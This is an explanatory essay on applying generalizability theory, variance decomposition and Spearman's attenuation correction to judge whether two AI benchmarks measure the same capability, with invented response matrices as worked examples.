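# Generalizability theory and whether two AI benchmarks measure the same capability

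## Why agreement between two benchmarks is ambiguous

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmark scores to compare models, and the scores also influence decisions about which models to adopt and how to govern them. Many benchmarks share a label, such as "reasoning" or "mathematics", and models that do well on one usually do well on others with the same label. It is harder to tell whether two such benchmarks measure the same capability. Researchers can study this with generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that dates from the 1960s, which separates real differences between test-takers from the several kinds of error in their scores. They can then estimate how closely two tests would agree if the chance selection of questions had no effect.

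Suppose that two reasoning benchmarks, A and B, test the same models and rank them similarly, with a correlation of 0.70. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, 0 means a model's rank on A doesn't help predict its rank on B, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. Values near 0.70 are easy to find. In *Benchmark^2*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 language models on 15 benchmarks and reported a correlation of 0.71 between BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and ARC, a set of science questions. They reported 0.70 between problems from the AMC school mathematics competitions and the harder OlympiadBench. Typical agreement may be lower. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.52 across 61 models and 24 benchmarks.

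### What a correlation of 0.70 could mean

A and B may measure a single capability but rank models differently because of the particular items each contains. A benchmark includes only some of the questions its makers might have written, and each question suits some models better than others, perhaps because a similar problem appeared in their training data. When there are few items, these chance advantages affect the rankings, and they affect them differently on A and B. In that case, longer versions of both tests would agree more closely, and with enough items they would agree almost perfectly.

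Alternatively, A and B may each precisely measure a different capability. Solving logic puzzles and drawing conclusions from a long document are different skills, but larger models with more training tend to be better at both, so the scores rise together. In that case, longer tests would leave the correlation at 0.70.

The 0.70 may also be too high, because A and B share something besides a capability. They may have questions in common, use the same answer format, or rely on the same AI model to grade the answers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with free-form answers. If A and B are both multiple-choice, some of their agreement may reflect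 skill at multiple choice. Adding more multiple-choice questions would not remove that part of the agreement, but changing the format of one test might.

Noise lowers the correlation, and shared features usually raise it. Both can affect the same pair of benchmarks, so the underlying relation could be stronger or weaker than 0.70. Low correlations are no easier to interpret. Desai and colleagues point out that two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because one is a bad test, or because their makers understood "reasoning" in different and equally defensible ways.

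### Response matrices, facets and universe scores

The correlation alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the models' answers to individual items contain more information. Researchers put the scores for these answers in a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. A correct answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The matrix below is invented and has four items per benchmark, far fewer than a real benchmark would have.

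| Model | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Score on A | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

A model's score on a benchmark is the average of its cells for that benchmark. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. One such correlation, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of models that the two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The four models make six pairs. Five keep their order and one, W and X, changes it, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's rank correlation, which is calculated from the difference between each model's two ranks, is 0.80 for the same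 table. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so it also depends on the size of the gaps between models.

One different item would have removed the disagreement in this table. W and X differ on only two items, A4 and B4. If the makers of B had replaced B4 with a question that W could answer and X could not, W would have come first on both benchmarks and both rank correlations would have been 1.

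In generalizability theory, a facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, uses the example of a writing test, where the facets are the writing prompts and the raters. For an AI benchmark, the facets include the items, the wording of the prompt and the judge. A model's universe score is its expected score, or long-run average, over all the items that might have been used. W scored 75% on the four items in B, but its universe score is the average it would reach over every question that B's makers would accept as a fair substitute. Nobody can observe that average directly, and the 75% is only an estimate of it.

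The universe score depends on what the investigator allows to vary. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition of a repeated measurement is correct for every purpose. One researcher may want to know how a model would do on new questions under the same prompt, and another how it would do under new prompts too. This choice can matter a lot for language models. Desai and colleagues, who gave models no worked examples, compared their rankings with those from HELM, an older evaluation suite that shows models a few before each question. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on four others, where a free-form answer had to match a label exactly. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets, but they compare rankings on the same benchmark.

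### Benchmark agreement testing

AI researchers nevertheless rely on correlations between benchmarks. In benchmark agreement testing, developers validate a new benchmark by correlating its results with those of established ones. They may cite high agreement as a sign that the new test measures a familiar ability, or that a short, cheap version can replace the full one. Developers who believe they have found a neglected ability cite low agreement instead.

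Researchers still use agreement with other benchmarks to validate a benchmark. *PetriBench* (2026), which introduces a test of reasoning about systems whose state changes, compares its model rankings with three indices from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and treats the strong match as evidence that the test captures broad reasoning ability. Qian and colleagues go further and give agreement a 30% weight in a benchmark's overall quality score. They measure it by averaging the benchmark's Kendall correlations with others in the same field, and they call anything above 0.7 high. Under this rule, a benchmark that measured an overlooked part of mathematics very well would lose marks. The averages are also uncertain because they are based on so few models. For BIG-Bench Hard, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.90, which covers nearly all of the range they call "moderate"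 and much of the range they call "high".

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined how far verdicts about whether benchmarks agree depend on the tester's own choices. They collected results for more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, with a cutoff of January 2024. The models are now old, but the difficulties the researchers found lie in the method and still apply.

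One difficulty is that the result depends on which established benchmark is used for comparison. The second version of Alpaca, a test of instruction following, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the LMSys Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades conversations. Researchers regard the Arena and MT-Bench as measures of similar abilities, yet with a pass mark of 0.7, Alpaca would have passed only when compared with the Arena.

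The choice of models matters at least as much. The correlation between the Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models Perlitz and colleagues included. Agreement was also lower among models of similar strength than among models drawn at random from the whole range. We would expect this if a few items are enough to reverse the order of closely matched models, as happened with W and X. Two benchmarks can agree well across a wide range of models simply because both separate weak models from strong ones, and such agreement is little help in choosing among the top five.

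Whether two benchmarks appear to agree also depends on the choice of statistic. Across pairs of benchmarks, Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations. On the line that Perlitz and colleagues fitted to their data, a Kendall correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81. Earlier studies set thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8, and one applied 0.8 to both rank and score correlations. Under that rule, a pair like A and B could meet the threshold on score correlation but not on rank correlation.

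They sensibly recommend combining several established benchmarks into one reference, using at least ten randomly sampled models, reporting agreement separately for closely ranked models, and judging a correlation against those that other benchmarks achieve. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Another version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, has the same diagnosis and approach.

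Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that even a steadier correlation can be interpreted in more than one way. They warn that high agreement does not prove that two benchmarks measure the same qualities, since strong models are strong at many tasks. They also note that noise within each benchmark limits how closely it can agree with any other, and they ask for methods that separate real disagreement from noise. Educational researchers have worked on that problem for more than a century.

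### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats a measurement, for example with new items. Validity is the extent to which the scores reflect what the test claims to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. Lee and Harris mention an arithmetic test on which poor readers lose points every time they take it, so the scores are consistent even though they partly measure reading. Similarly, two AI benchmarks meant to measure reasoning could be highly reliable and agree closely, yet both fail to measure it. Bean et al. (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed the literature on language model benchmarks and found recurring problems in what they measure, which tasks they use and how they score answers. Adding more items of the same kind would not fix these problems. Generalizability theory deals mainly with reliability. It can help show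 whether two benchmarks measure the same thing, but identifying what they measure takes other evidence.

### From Spearman's correction to generalizability theory

Charles Spearman published a way to correct a correlation for noise in 1904. He had noticed that repeated measurements of the same mental trait in the same people did not match perfectly. If a test does not correlate perfectly even with a repetition of itself, its correlation with any other test will come out too low. Spearman therefore scaled the observed correlation up according to how noisy each test is. In the same paper, he divided an observed score into a true score and an error, a division that became the basis of classical test theory (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*).

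The statistician Karl Pearson attacked Spearman's correction at once. Pearson had found that brothers resembled each other with a correlation of about 0.5, in mental as well as physical traits, and Spearman had corrected the mental figure to 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula came without proof and was "clearly wrong", because in some cases it gave correlations above 1. Spearman published a proof in 1907 and later attributed the impossible values to sampling error, advising researchers to set them to 1. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, also describes a deeper objection, which William Brown raised in 1910, that the errors might not be random. Spearman answered that the correction applied only to accidental errors. If the errors on two tests were linked, as when a person is ill on the day of both, the investigator needed a better experiment. Errors on two AI benchmarks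 are linked in the same way if both use an AI judge that overrates one model's style.

Later researchers found more convenient ways to estimate the noise. In 1910 Spearman and Brown each published a formula that needed only the two halves of one test, and in 1937 Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson showed how to use the scores on individual items. The correction is still useful for telling whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two measures are unrelated. However, Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, repeats the warning that it does not replace precise measurement.

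Classical test theory puts all error into a single term, so it does not distinguish a harsh rater from an unlucky prompt when an essay gets an unfair mark. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out to separate such sources of error, drawing on analysis of variance, which divides the variation in data among its causes. NCME's writing test shows why the separation matters. With three prompts and two raters, generalizability theory's measure of reliability is 0.74 if a repeat of the test could use new prompts as well as new raters, and 0.88 if every repeat would use the same prompts. Both figures come from the same essays and marks, and they differ only because of the universe assumed, meaning the set of prompts and raters that a repeat could use.

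According to Brennan, in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, the essentials of generalizability theory were in place in technical reports from 1960 and 1961. The first journal article followed in 1963. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, observe that most researchers date the theory from *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, the 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. In the decade after the technical reports, the theory also gained a multivariate form, which handles several scores for each person at once. A comparison of two benchmarks has that structure, with models in place of people and two scores for each model.

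## Splitting one benchmark's scores into model, item and interaction variance

Before correcting a correlation for noise, researchers must estimate how much noise each benchmark contains, which they can do from its response matrix. Scores in the matrix vary partly because some models are better than others and partly because some items are harder than others. The rest of the variation comes from models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular items.

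The simplest version of the method needs a crossed design, in which every model answers every item. Each cell of the matrix is then a sum of five parts:

score = grand mean + model effect + item effect + interaction + residual

The grand mean is the average over all models and all items that might have been used. A model effect is the model's universe score minus the grand mean, and an item effect is how much easier or harder than average the item is for models in general. The interaction is a model's special strength or weakness on a particular item, and the residual is random variation in a single run. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, a guide for language examiners, assumes that these effects average zero and are independent. Their variances then add up to the total variance of the cells.

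Most benchmark results contain only one answer from each model to each item, which is too few to separate the model-item interaction from random variation in the answers. The interaction and the residual therefore form a single term, the variance that the model and item effects leave unexplained.

### Estimating the variances from mean squares

A model's average over n items contains the model's own effect, the average of the n item effects, and the average of n remainders. The item effects are the same for every model, so they shift all the averages equally and don't change the differences between them. Averaging n independent remainders divides their variance by n. The expected variance of the models' averages is therefore the model variance plus 1/n times the remainder variance.

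Analysis of variance works with mean squares, which are rescaled versions of such variances. The mean square for models is the sample variance of the models' averages multiplied by the number of items. The mean square for items is the sample variance of the items' averages multiplied by the number of models. For the remainder, it is the sum of the squared remainders divided by (models − 1) × (items − 1). Their expected values are:

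- models: remainder variance + number of items × model variance
- items: remainder variance + number of models × item variance
- remainder: remainder variance

Setting the observed mean squares equal to these expected values and solving gives the estimators:

- model variance = (mean square for models − mean square for remainder) / number of items
- item variance = (mean square for items − mean square for remainder) / number of models
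- remainder variance = mean square for remainder

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, derives the same estimators for right-or-wrong answers. The estimators require random sampling of models and items, but they don't require scores to follow a bell curve, so they still apply when every score is 0 or 1.

### A worked example

In this invented matrix, four models answer five items once each.

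| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The models' averages differ from the grand mean of 0.55 by 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.35, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.19. Multiplying by five items and dividing by three, one less than the number of models, gives a mean square for models of 0.3167. The squared differences for the items add up to 0.425. Multiplying by four models and dividing by four, one less than the number of items, gives a mean square for items of 0.4250.

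Each cell's remainder is its actual score minus its expected score. Model 3 is slightly better than average (+0.05) and item 5 is hard (−0.30), so the expected score in that cell is 0.55 + 0.05 − 0.30, or 0.30. Model 3 got the item right, so the remainder is 0.70. Model 1, the best of the four, had an expected score of 0.50 on the same item but got it wrong, so its remainder is −0.50. The squared remainders of all 20 cells add up to 2.30, and dividing by 3 × 4 gives 0.1917.

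| Source | Mean square | Estimated variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.3167 | (0.3167 − 0.1917) / 5 = 0.0250 | 9% |
| Items | 0.4250 | (0.4250 − 0.1917) / 4 = 0.0583 | 21% |
| Remainder | 0.1917 | 0.1917 | 70% |

A single answer thus carries little information about which model is better. Tests of people can show a similar pattern. Verhelst reports variances in five countries for a reading scale from PISA, the international survey of school students. Differences between students made up 13% to 22% of the total variance, and interaction between students and items made up 50% to 61%.

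Averaging over items makes the scores more dependable. The generalizability coefficient compares the model variance with the noise that is left in an average:

generalizability coefficient = model variance / (model variance + remainder variance / number of items)

For five items this is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0383), or 0.39. Verhelst explains that this is the correlation to expect between the models' scores on these five items and their scores on another five drawn at random from the same universe. It also equals Cronbach's alpha, the reliability statistic that test developers report most often. The square root of the coefficient, 0.63, estimates the correlation between observed and universe scores, which limits how well one benchmark can correlate with another.

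### Rankings and absolute scores

The formula omits item variance because item variance cannot change a ranking when every model answers the same items. Replacing item 1, which every model got right, with a question no model could answer would lower all four scores by 0.20 and leave their order the same.

Item variance can change a ranking when models answer different items. Suppose model 2 had answered only items 4 and 5, and model 4 only items 1 and 2. Model 4 would lead by 50% to 0%, although it is far behind on the full test. This can happen if some runs crash, if a benchmark replaces its questions after some models have been tested, or if researchers save money by giving each model its own random selection of items. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a study of leaderboards for AI agents, point out that item effects cancel only if the models are scored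 on the same items with the same weights. On the leaderboards they studied, many combinations of model, task and supporting software were missing.

Shared items noticeably reduce the score gap needed to distinguish two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models near 50% accuracy, the gap must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the analysis treats their scores as unrelated, but only about 8 if it compares the models question by question.

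Shared items do not help when a score has to meet a fixed standard. If a company will adopt any model that scores above 70%, an easy selection of questions could push all of its candidates over the line. Verhelst's example is a vocabulary test with 50 words drawn from a dictionary, which examiners use to estimate what proportion of the whole dictionary a student knows. For such purposes item variance is also error:

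absolute coefficient = model variance / (model variance + (item variance + remainder variance) / number of items)

For the worked matrix this is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.05), or 0.33. The typical error in a model's score (the square root of the error variance) is 20 percentage points for comparisons on the same items and 22 points for absolute scores. The gap between the two coefficients grows as items vary more in difficulty.

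The names of these coefficients vary between sources. Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, reserves "generalizability coefficient" for the relative version and calls the absolute one the "index of dependability". Verhelst calls both of them generalizability coefficients, one for relative and one for absolute decisions. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter at first uses "generalizability coefficient" for the model variance divided by the total variance of a single answer, including item variance. On the worked matrix that ratio is 0.025 / 0.275, or 0.09. The chapter's later part on test design uses the standard formula, which gives 0.39 for the same data. Interpreting a published coefficient therefore requires knowing whether its denominator includes item variance and how many items it assumes.

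### Projecting reliability to other test lengths

Brennan distinguishes between a G study, which estimates the variances, and a D study, which uses them to predict how a different design would perform. For a design with one facet, the prediction only requires a new number of items in the formulas. The worked matrix gives these results:

| Number of items | Generalizability coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
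|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

A generalizability coefficient of 0.80 requires 31 items, or 40 if absolute scores matter. Going from 5 items to 50 raises the coefficient far more than going from 50 to 100, because averaging over 50 items already removes most of the noise.

The relative projection is the same as the Spearman-Brown formula of 1910. If a test has reliability r and becomes k times as long, its new reliability is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.39 and k = 10, the formula again gives 0.87.

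Ellis (2023) proves in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* that the formula holds approximately for long tests if the items come at random from a large pool and their errors are independent, even when the items draw on many different abilities. This condition is weaker than the one textbooks often give, which is that the items must be interchangeable, and benchmark items rarely are. Short tests are less predictable. In Ellis's simulations, short tests of several abilities tended to look more reliable than they should, so the formula's predictions for longer versions were too high. Short tests of one ability had almost no such bias.

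Chance also affects which items a short test includes. In one of Ellis's examples, the true variance is 1 and there are three kinds of item, with error variances of 3, 6 and 9. A test of three items with error variance 3 has a reliability of 0.50, and one of three items with error variance 9 has a reliability of 0.25, although both could come from the same pool.

The projection applies only to adding similar items under the same conditions. Harder items could change all three variances. Adding items cannot remove an error that affects a model on every item, such as an AI judge's preference for that model's style. In a matrix with a single judge, this preference is part of the estimated model variance, so the coefficient is higher than it would be for generalizing to other judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that under one judge the coefficient approaches a ceiling below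 1, which depends on how much judges disagree about which models are better.

### What repeated runs add

The remainder in the worked example includes model 3's unexpected success on item 5. Model 3 may be reliably good at that kind of problem, which would be interaction, or it may have been lucky, in which case it would probably fail on a second run. One answer can't show which explanation is right. In the formula, the interaction and the residual each have one value per combination of model and item, so no calculation can separate them when each combination has only one answer.

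Repeated runs give each cell several answers, and the differences among them can only be residual noise. Suppose researchers run the worked example a second time and four of the 20 answers change. A cell with one right and one wrong answer has a sample variance of 0.5, and the other cells have none, so the average across cells, 4 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.10, estimates the residual variance. If the total remainder for a single run stays at 0.1917, subtracting 0.10 leaves an interaction variance of about 0.092.

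With both numbers, the researchers can compare different ways to spend their budget. The error variance of a model's average becomes:

interaction variance / items + residual variance / (items × runs)

Running the five items twice would raise the generalizability coefficient from 0.39 to 0.47. Running ten items once, which takes the same number of answers, would raise it to 0.57. Even unlimited runs of the original five items would raise it only to 0.58, because repeating items does not reduce the interaction variance.

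The split also shows why stable results on a rerun can be misleading. In this example, the expected correlation between the models' scores is 0.68 for two runs of the same five items and 0.39 for two different sets of five. Verhelst imagines a student who happened to practice last week on exercises very like some of the test items. The student benefits every time that test is used, but would not on a different test. A model that saw a few of the questions in training has the same kind of advantage.

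Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested the value of repetition by giving 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs, pass or fail, for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval around a typical model's score by only 14%, and by at most 23% for any model in the main analysis. They still recommend two or three runs, which are enough to estimate the separate variances, unlike a single run. They estimate that repetition becomes cost-effective once writing and checking a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating an answer.

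Wang found that across many benchmarks, run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over runs helped a great deal. On HumanEval, it reduced the gap needed for significance from 8 points to between 2 and 4. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results, but the two studies measure different things. Zhou and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in one model's score, which includes the chance of drawing easy or hard problems. Wang compares two models on the same questions, so item difficulty cancels and the question noise comes only from the interaction between model and item. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also matters. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 where they could. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and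 run-to-run noise was larger at 0.8.

Researchers also have to repeat the step whose inconsistency they want to measure. Verhelst describes a music contest in which each musician plays a piece once before a whole jury. If a musician has a bad moment, every juror hears it, and the low marks look like a real weakness on that piece. Similarly, asking an AI judge to grade one answer three times reveals the judge's inconsistency but not the model's. The grading software can hide even the judge's inconsistency. Anand requested three gradings of each answer and found at first that 99.8% of the repeats were identical, because the software was returning stored copies of the first response.

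### Negative variance estimates

An estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance cannot, because the estimators subtract one mean square from another. This happens in the worked example if model 4 is removed. The other three models average 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60. The mean square for models drops to 0.0667, and the mean square for the remainder rises to 0.2333. The estimated model variance is then (0.0667 − 0.2333) / 5, or −0.033. Chance alone would be expected to spread the scores of three equally good models further apart than this, so the data contain no evidence that the models differ.

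A negative estimate usually means the true variance is close to zero, although small samples also produce negative estimates when the true variance is larger. *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013) cites an analysis showing that a variance just above zero had a high probability of giving a negative estimate in designs with fewer than five groups and fewer than 25 repetitions.

Researchers usually replace a negative variance estimate with zero, but they disagree about when to do it. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, replaces negative estimates before calculating any coefficients. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps them when calculating the other variances and sets them to zero only in the published results. Anand also keeps them when computing the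 total error, so that rounding up cannot make a benchmark look better or worse at that step. The choice matters most in designs with several facets, where one estimate is used to calculate others. Bayesian methods avoid the problem by allowing only non-negative values, as in the intervals that *Analysis of variance* reports. The estimates then always look sensible, but the constraint adds no information about models that the data cannot distinguish.

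Even a positive estimate deserves caution when there are few models. In the full worked example, the mean square for models is 1.65 times the mean square for the remainder. A standard F test, which checks whether such a ratio could be due to chance, would require a ratio of about 3.5 for a matrix of this size. The coefficient of 0.39 and the projection of 0.87 for 50 items are therefore both compatible with no real difference between the models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which analyzed safety scores for five models, reports a similarly uncertain generalizability coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. A reliable estimate of how much models vary requires more models, because adding items only makes each model's score more precise.

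### Probabilities and log-odds

The worked example uses the probability scale, on which a model's universe score is its average chance of a correct answer. Many researchers instead use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 95% chance has log-odds of about 3. The Stanford AIMS Lab writes the log-odds of a correct answer as the model's ability minus the item's difficulty plus an interaction.

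The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Suppose one model is one unit of log-odds ahead of another on every item, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. On an item of medium difficulty, their log-odds might be 0.5 and −0.5, which correspond to 62% and 38% chances of a correct answer. On an easy item, they might be 4 and 3, or 98% and 95%. The gap is 24 percentage points on the first item and 3 on the second, so there is an interaction on the probability scale.

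The residual also changes. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of a single answer is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and less than 0.05 when p is 95%. On the log-odds scale, the usual statistical model fixes the residual at π²/3, or about 3.29, for every cell. Hardy and colleagues use the log-odds scale because methods that treat right-or-wrong answers as continuous measurements can be badly wrong when nearly every model passes or fails. They rarely had repeated runs, so their remainder still mixes residual noise with the highest-order interaction.

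Coefficients calculated on the probability scale are not comparable with those calculated on the log-odds scale. The probability scale suits questions about published scores, which are usually averages of right and wrong answers. The log-odds scale is better for estimating an underlying ability, especially when the items range from very easy to very hard.

### When the top models saturate a test

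A benchmark can have a high generalizability coefficient and still fail to separate the best models. The coefficient is an average over the whole group, and a few weak models can account for most of the model variance, as model 4 did in the worked example.

Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for reliability at a particular level of ability: 1 minus 1 / (test information × variance of ability). Test information is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all items, where p is the model's chance of answering an item correctly. It measures how precisely the test can estimate that model's ability. On a test of 100 equally difficult items, with a variance of ability of 1 on the log-odds scale, a model that scores 60% has test information of 24 and reliability of 0.96. Reliability is 0.79 for a model that scores 95% and 0.49 for one that scores 98%. At 99% the formula gives a value just below zero, so the test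 can hardly distinguish such a model from others of similar ability.

Leading models are also close to one another in ability, which lowers reliability further. Anand had AI judges score 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt setups each. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in scores. Among ten current frontier models, that share fell to 2.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark designed to separate strong models, the share fell proportionally less, from 19.2% to 15.7%.

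Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judged nearly half of 60 language benchmarks to be saturated, based on the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models and the uncertainty in that gap. The exact proportion depends heavily on their assumptions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of items with its square root, so a test of 1,000 items counted as about 32. When they used the full number, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their calculation also treats the models' errors as independent, so comparing the answers item by item might separate some models that it counts as tied.

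The usual remedy is to add items that match the ability of the models being compared. Anand took a related approach, selecting questions that had separated five systems in a trial run. Across the full group, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance, far more than on MT-Bench. Among the frontier models the share was only 1.9%, so questions that separate a wide range of systems may be of little use for comparing the best ones.

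## Comparing two benchmarks after removing item noise

Researchers can use the variances from the two response matrices to estimate how much of the gap between a correlation of 0.70 and a perfect correlation could be due to noise. They first estimate the variances for each benchmark separately, then calculate the covariance between the benchmarks. For each model, they subtract the average score on A from its score on A, do the same for B, and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products over the models. It is positive when models that score above average on A also tend to score above average on B.

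### What two sets of scores share

The same models must take both benchmarks. A model's score on A minus the average score of all models on A equals its universe score minus the average universe score, plus an error. The error is the average of the model's remainders on the items in A. Scores on B have the same structure. Item difficulty cancels, as it did for rankings on a single benchmark.

The covariance of two sums is the total of the covariances between their parts:

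covariance of observed scores =
- covariance of the universe scores on A and B
- plus covariance of universe scores on A with errors on B
- plus covariance of universe scores on B with errors on A
- plus covariance of errors on A with errors on B

With randomly drawn items, each model's expected error is zero whatever its universe score, so the two mixed terms are zero on average. The last term is also zero on average if the errors are independent, meaning a model that was lucky on A is no more likely than any other to be lucky on B. Shared questions or a shared judge can make the errors dependent. If they are independent, only the covariance of the universe scores is left, so noise increases the variance of the scores on each benchmark but, on average, adds nothing to the covariance between them.

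Multivariate generalizability theory is built on this result. Lee and Harris explain it with a test that has two content categories. Every person answers every item, but each item belongs to only one category. The person effects have a variance in each category and a covariance between the two categories, whereas the item effects and remainders have only variances. The investigator estimates the variances separately for each category from the usual mean squares, and the covariance directly from the observed scores.

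The two parts need not have the same sources of error. Lee and Harris also describe an exam with a multiple-choice section and a written section that has raters as an additional facet. The observed covariance still estimates the universe-score covariance, because the two sections share only the people taking the exam. A comparison between an automatically graded benchmark and one graded by AI judges has the same form.

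Dividing the covariance by the spread of the universe scores gives the universe-score correlation:

universe-score correlation = covariance of universe scores / √(model variance on A × model variance on B)

### The attenuation formula

The observed correlation has the same covariance on top but a larger denominator, because observed scores vary more than universe scores:

observed correlation = covariance / √(observed variance on A × observed variance on B)

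The reliability of a benchmark (its generalizability coefficient) is its model variance divided by the observed variance of its scores. The observed variance is therefore the model variance divided by the reliability. Substituting this for both benchmarks gives the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = universe-score correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

To correct an observed correlation between two measures, researchers divide it by the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. Spearman gave the same formula in *General Intelligence* in 1904, using the average correlation among repeated measurements of each trait as the reliability for that trait. He described the corrected value as the limit the observed correlation would approach as the measurements improved.

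The highest correlation to expect between two noisy tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because a universe-score correlation cannot exceed 1. If only one measure is noisy, the limit is the square root of its reliability. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges, estimates a reliability of 0.093 for average human ratings at the occupation level. Under the usual assumptions about error, even a perfect measure of the underlying occupation scores would correlate with those averages at only about 0.30.

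The reliabilities used to correct the correlation must account for the same noise that lowered it. If A and B contain different items, the correction needs the reliability for new items. Using the higher reliability from a rerun of the same items would remove only the run-to-run noise and leave the correlation too low.

Under these assumptions, the formula is exact for Pearson correlations. It is only approximate for rank correlations, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out, so the 0.70 in the following example is a Pearson correlation.

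### Two explanations of the same 0.70

Suppose the model variance is 0.02 on A and 0.01 on B, so the universe scores have standard deviations of about 14 and 10 percentage points. The remainder variance of a single answer is 0.18 on A and 0.20 on B. The observed correlation is 0.70, and only the number of items differs between the two cases:

| | Short benchmarks | Long benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
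| Items in A | 100 | 1,000 |
| Items in B | 30 | 1,000 |
| Reliability of A | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0018) = 0.917 | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.00018) = 0.991 |
| Reliability of B | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0067) = 0.600 | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0002) = 0.980 |
| Square root of their product | 0.742 | 0.986 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.70 / 0.742 = 0.94 | 0.70 / 0.986 = 0.71 |

For the short benchmarks, 0.70 is close to the highest correlation expected from such noisy scores, so the universe scores correlate almost perfectly. The long benchmarks have little noise to remove, so the models that do well on A really do differ considerably from those that do well on B.

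The two explanations predict different results for longer tests. Expanding both short benchmarks to 1,000 items of the same kind should raise their observed correlation from 0.70 to about 0.93. The long benchmarks already have 1,000 items, and adding more could raise their correlation by only about 0.01.

The formula also shows which test to lengthen. In the short case, most of the noise comes from B, so adding items to B helps more. Increasing B from 30 items to 100 would raise the expected correlation from 0.70 to about 0.82, while increasing A from 100 items to 1,000 would raise it only to 0.73.

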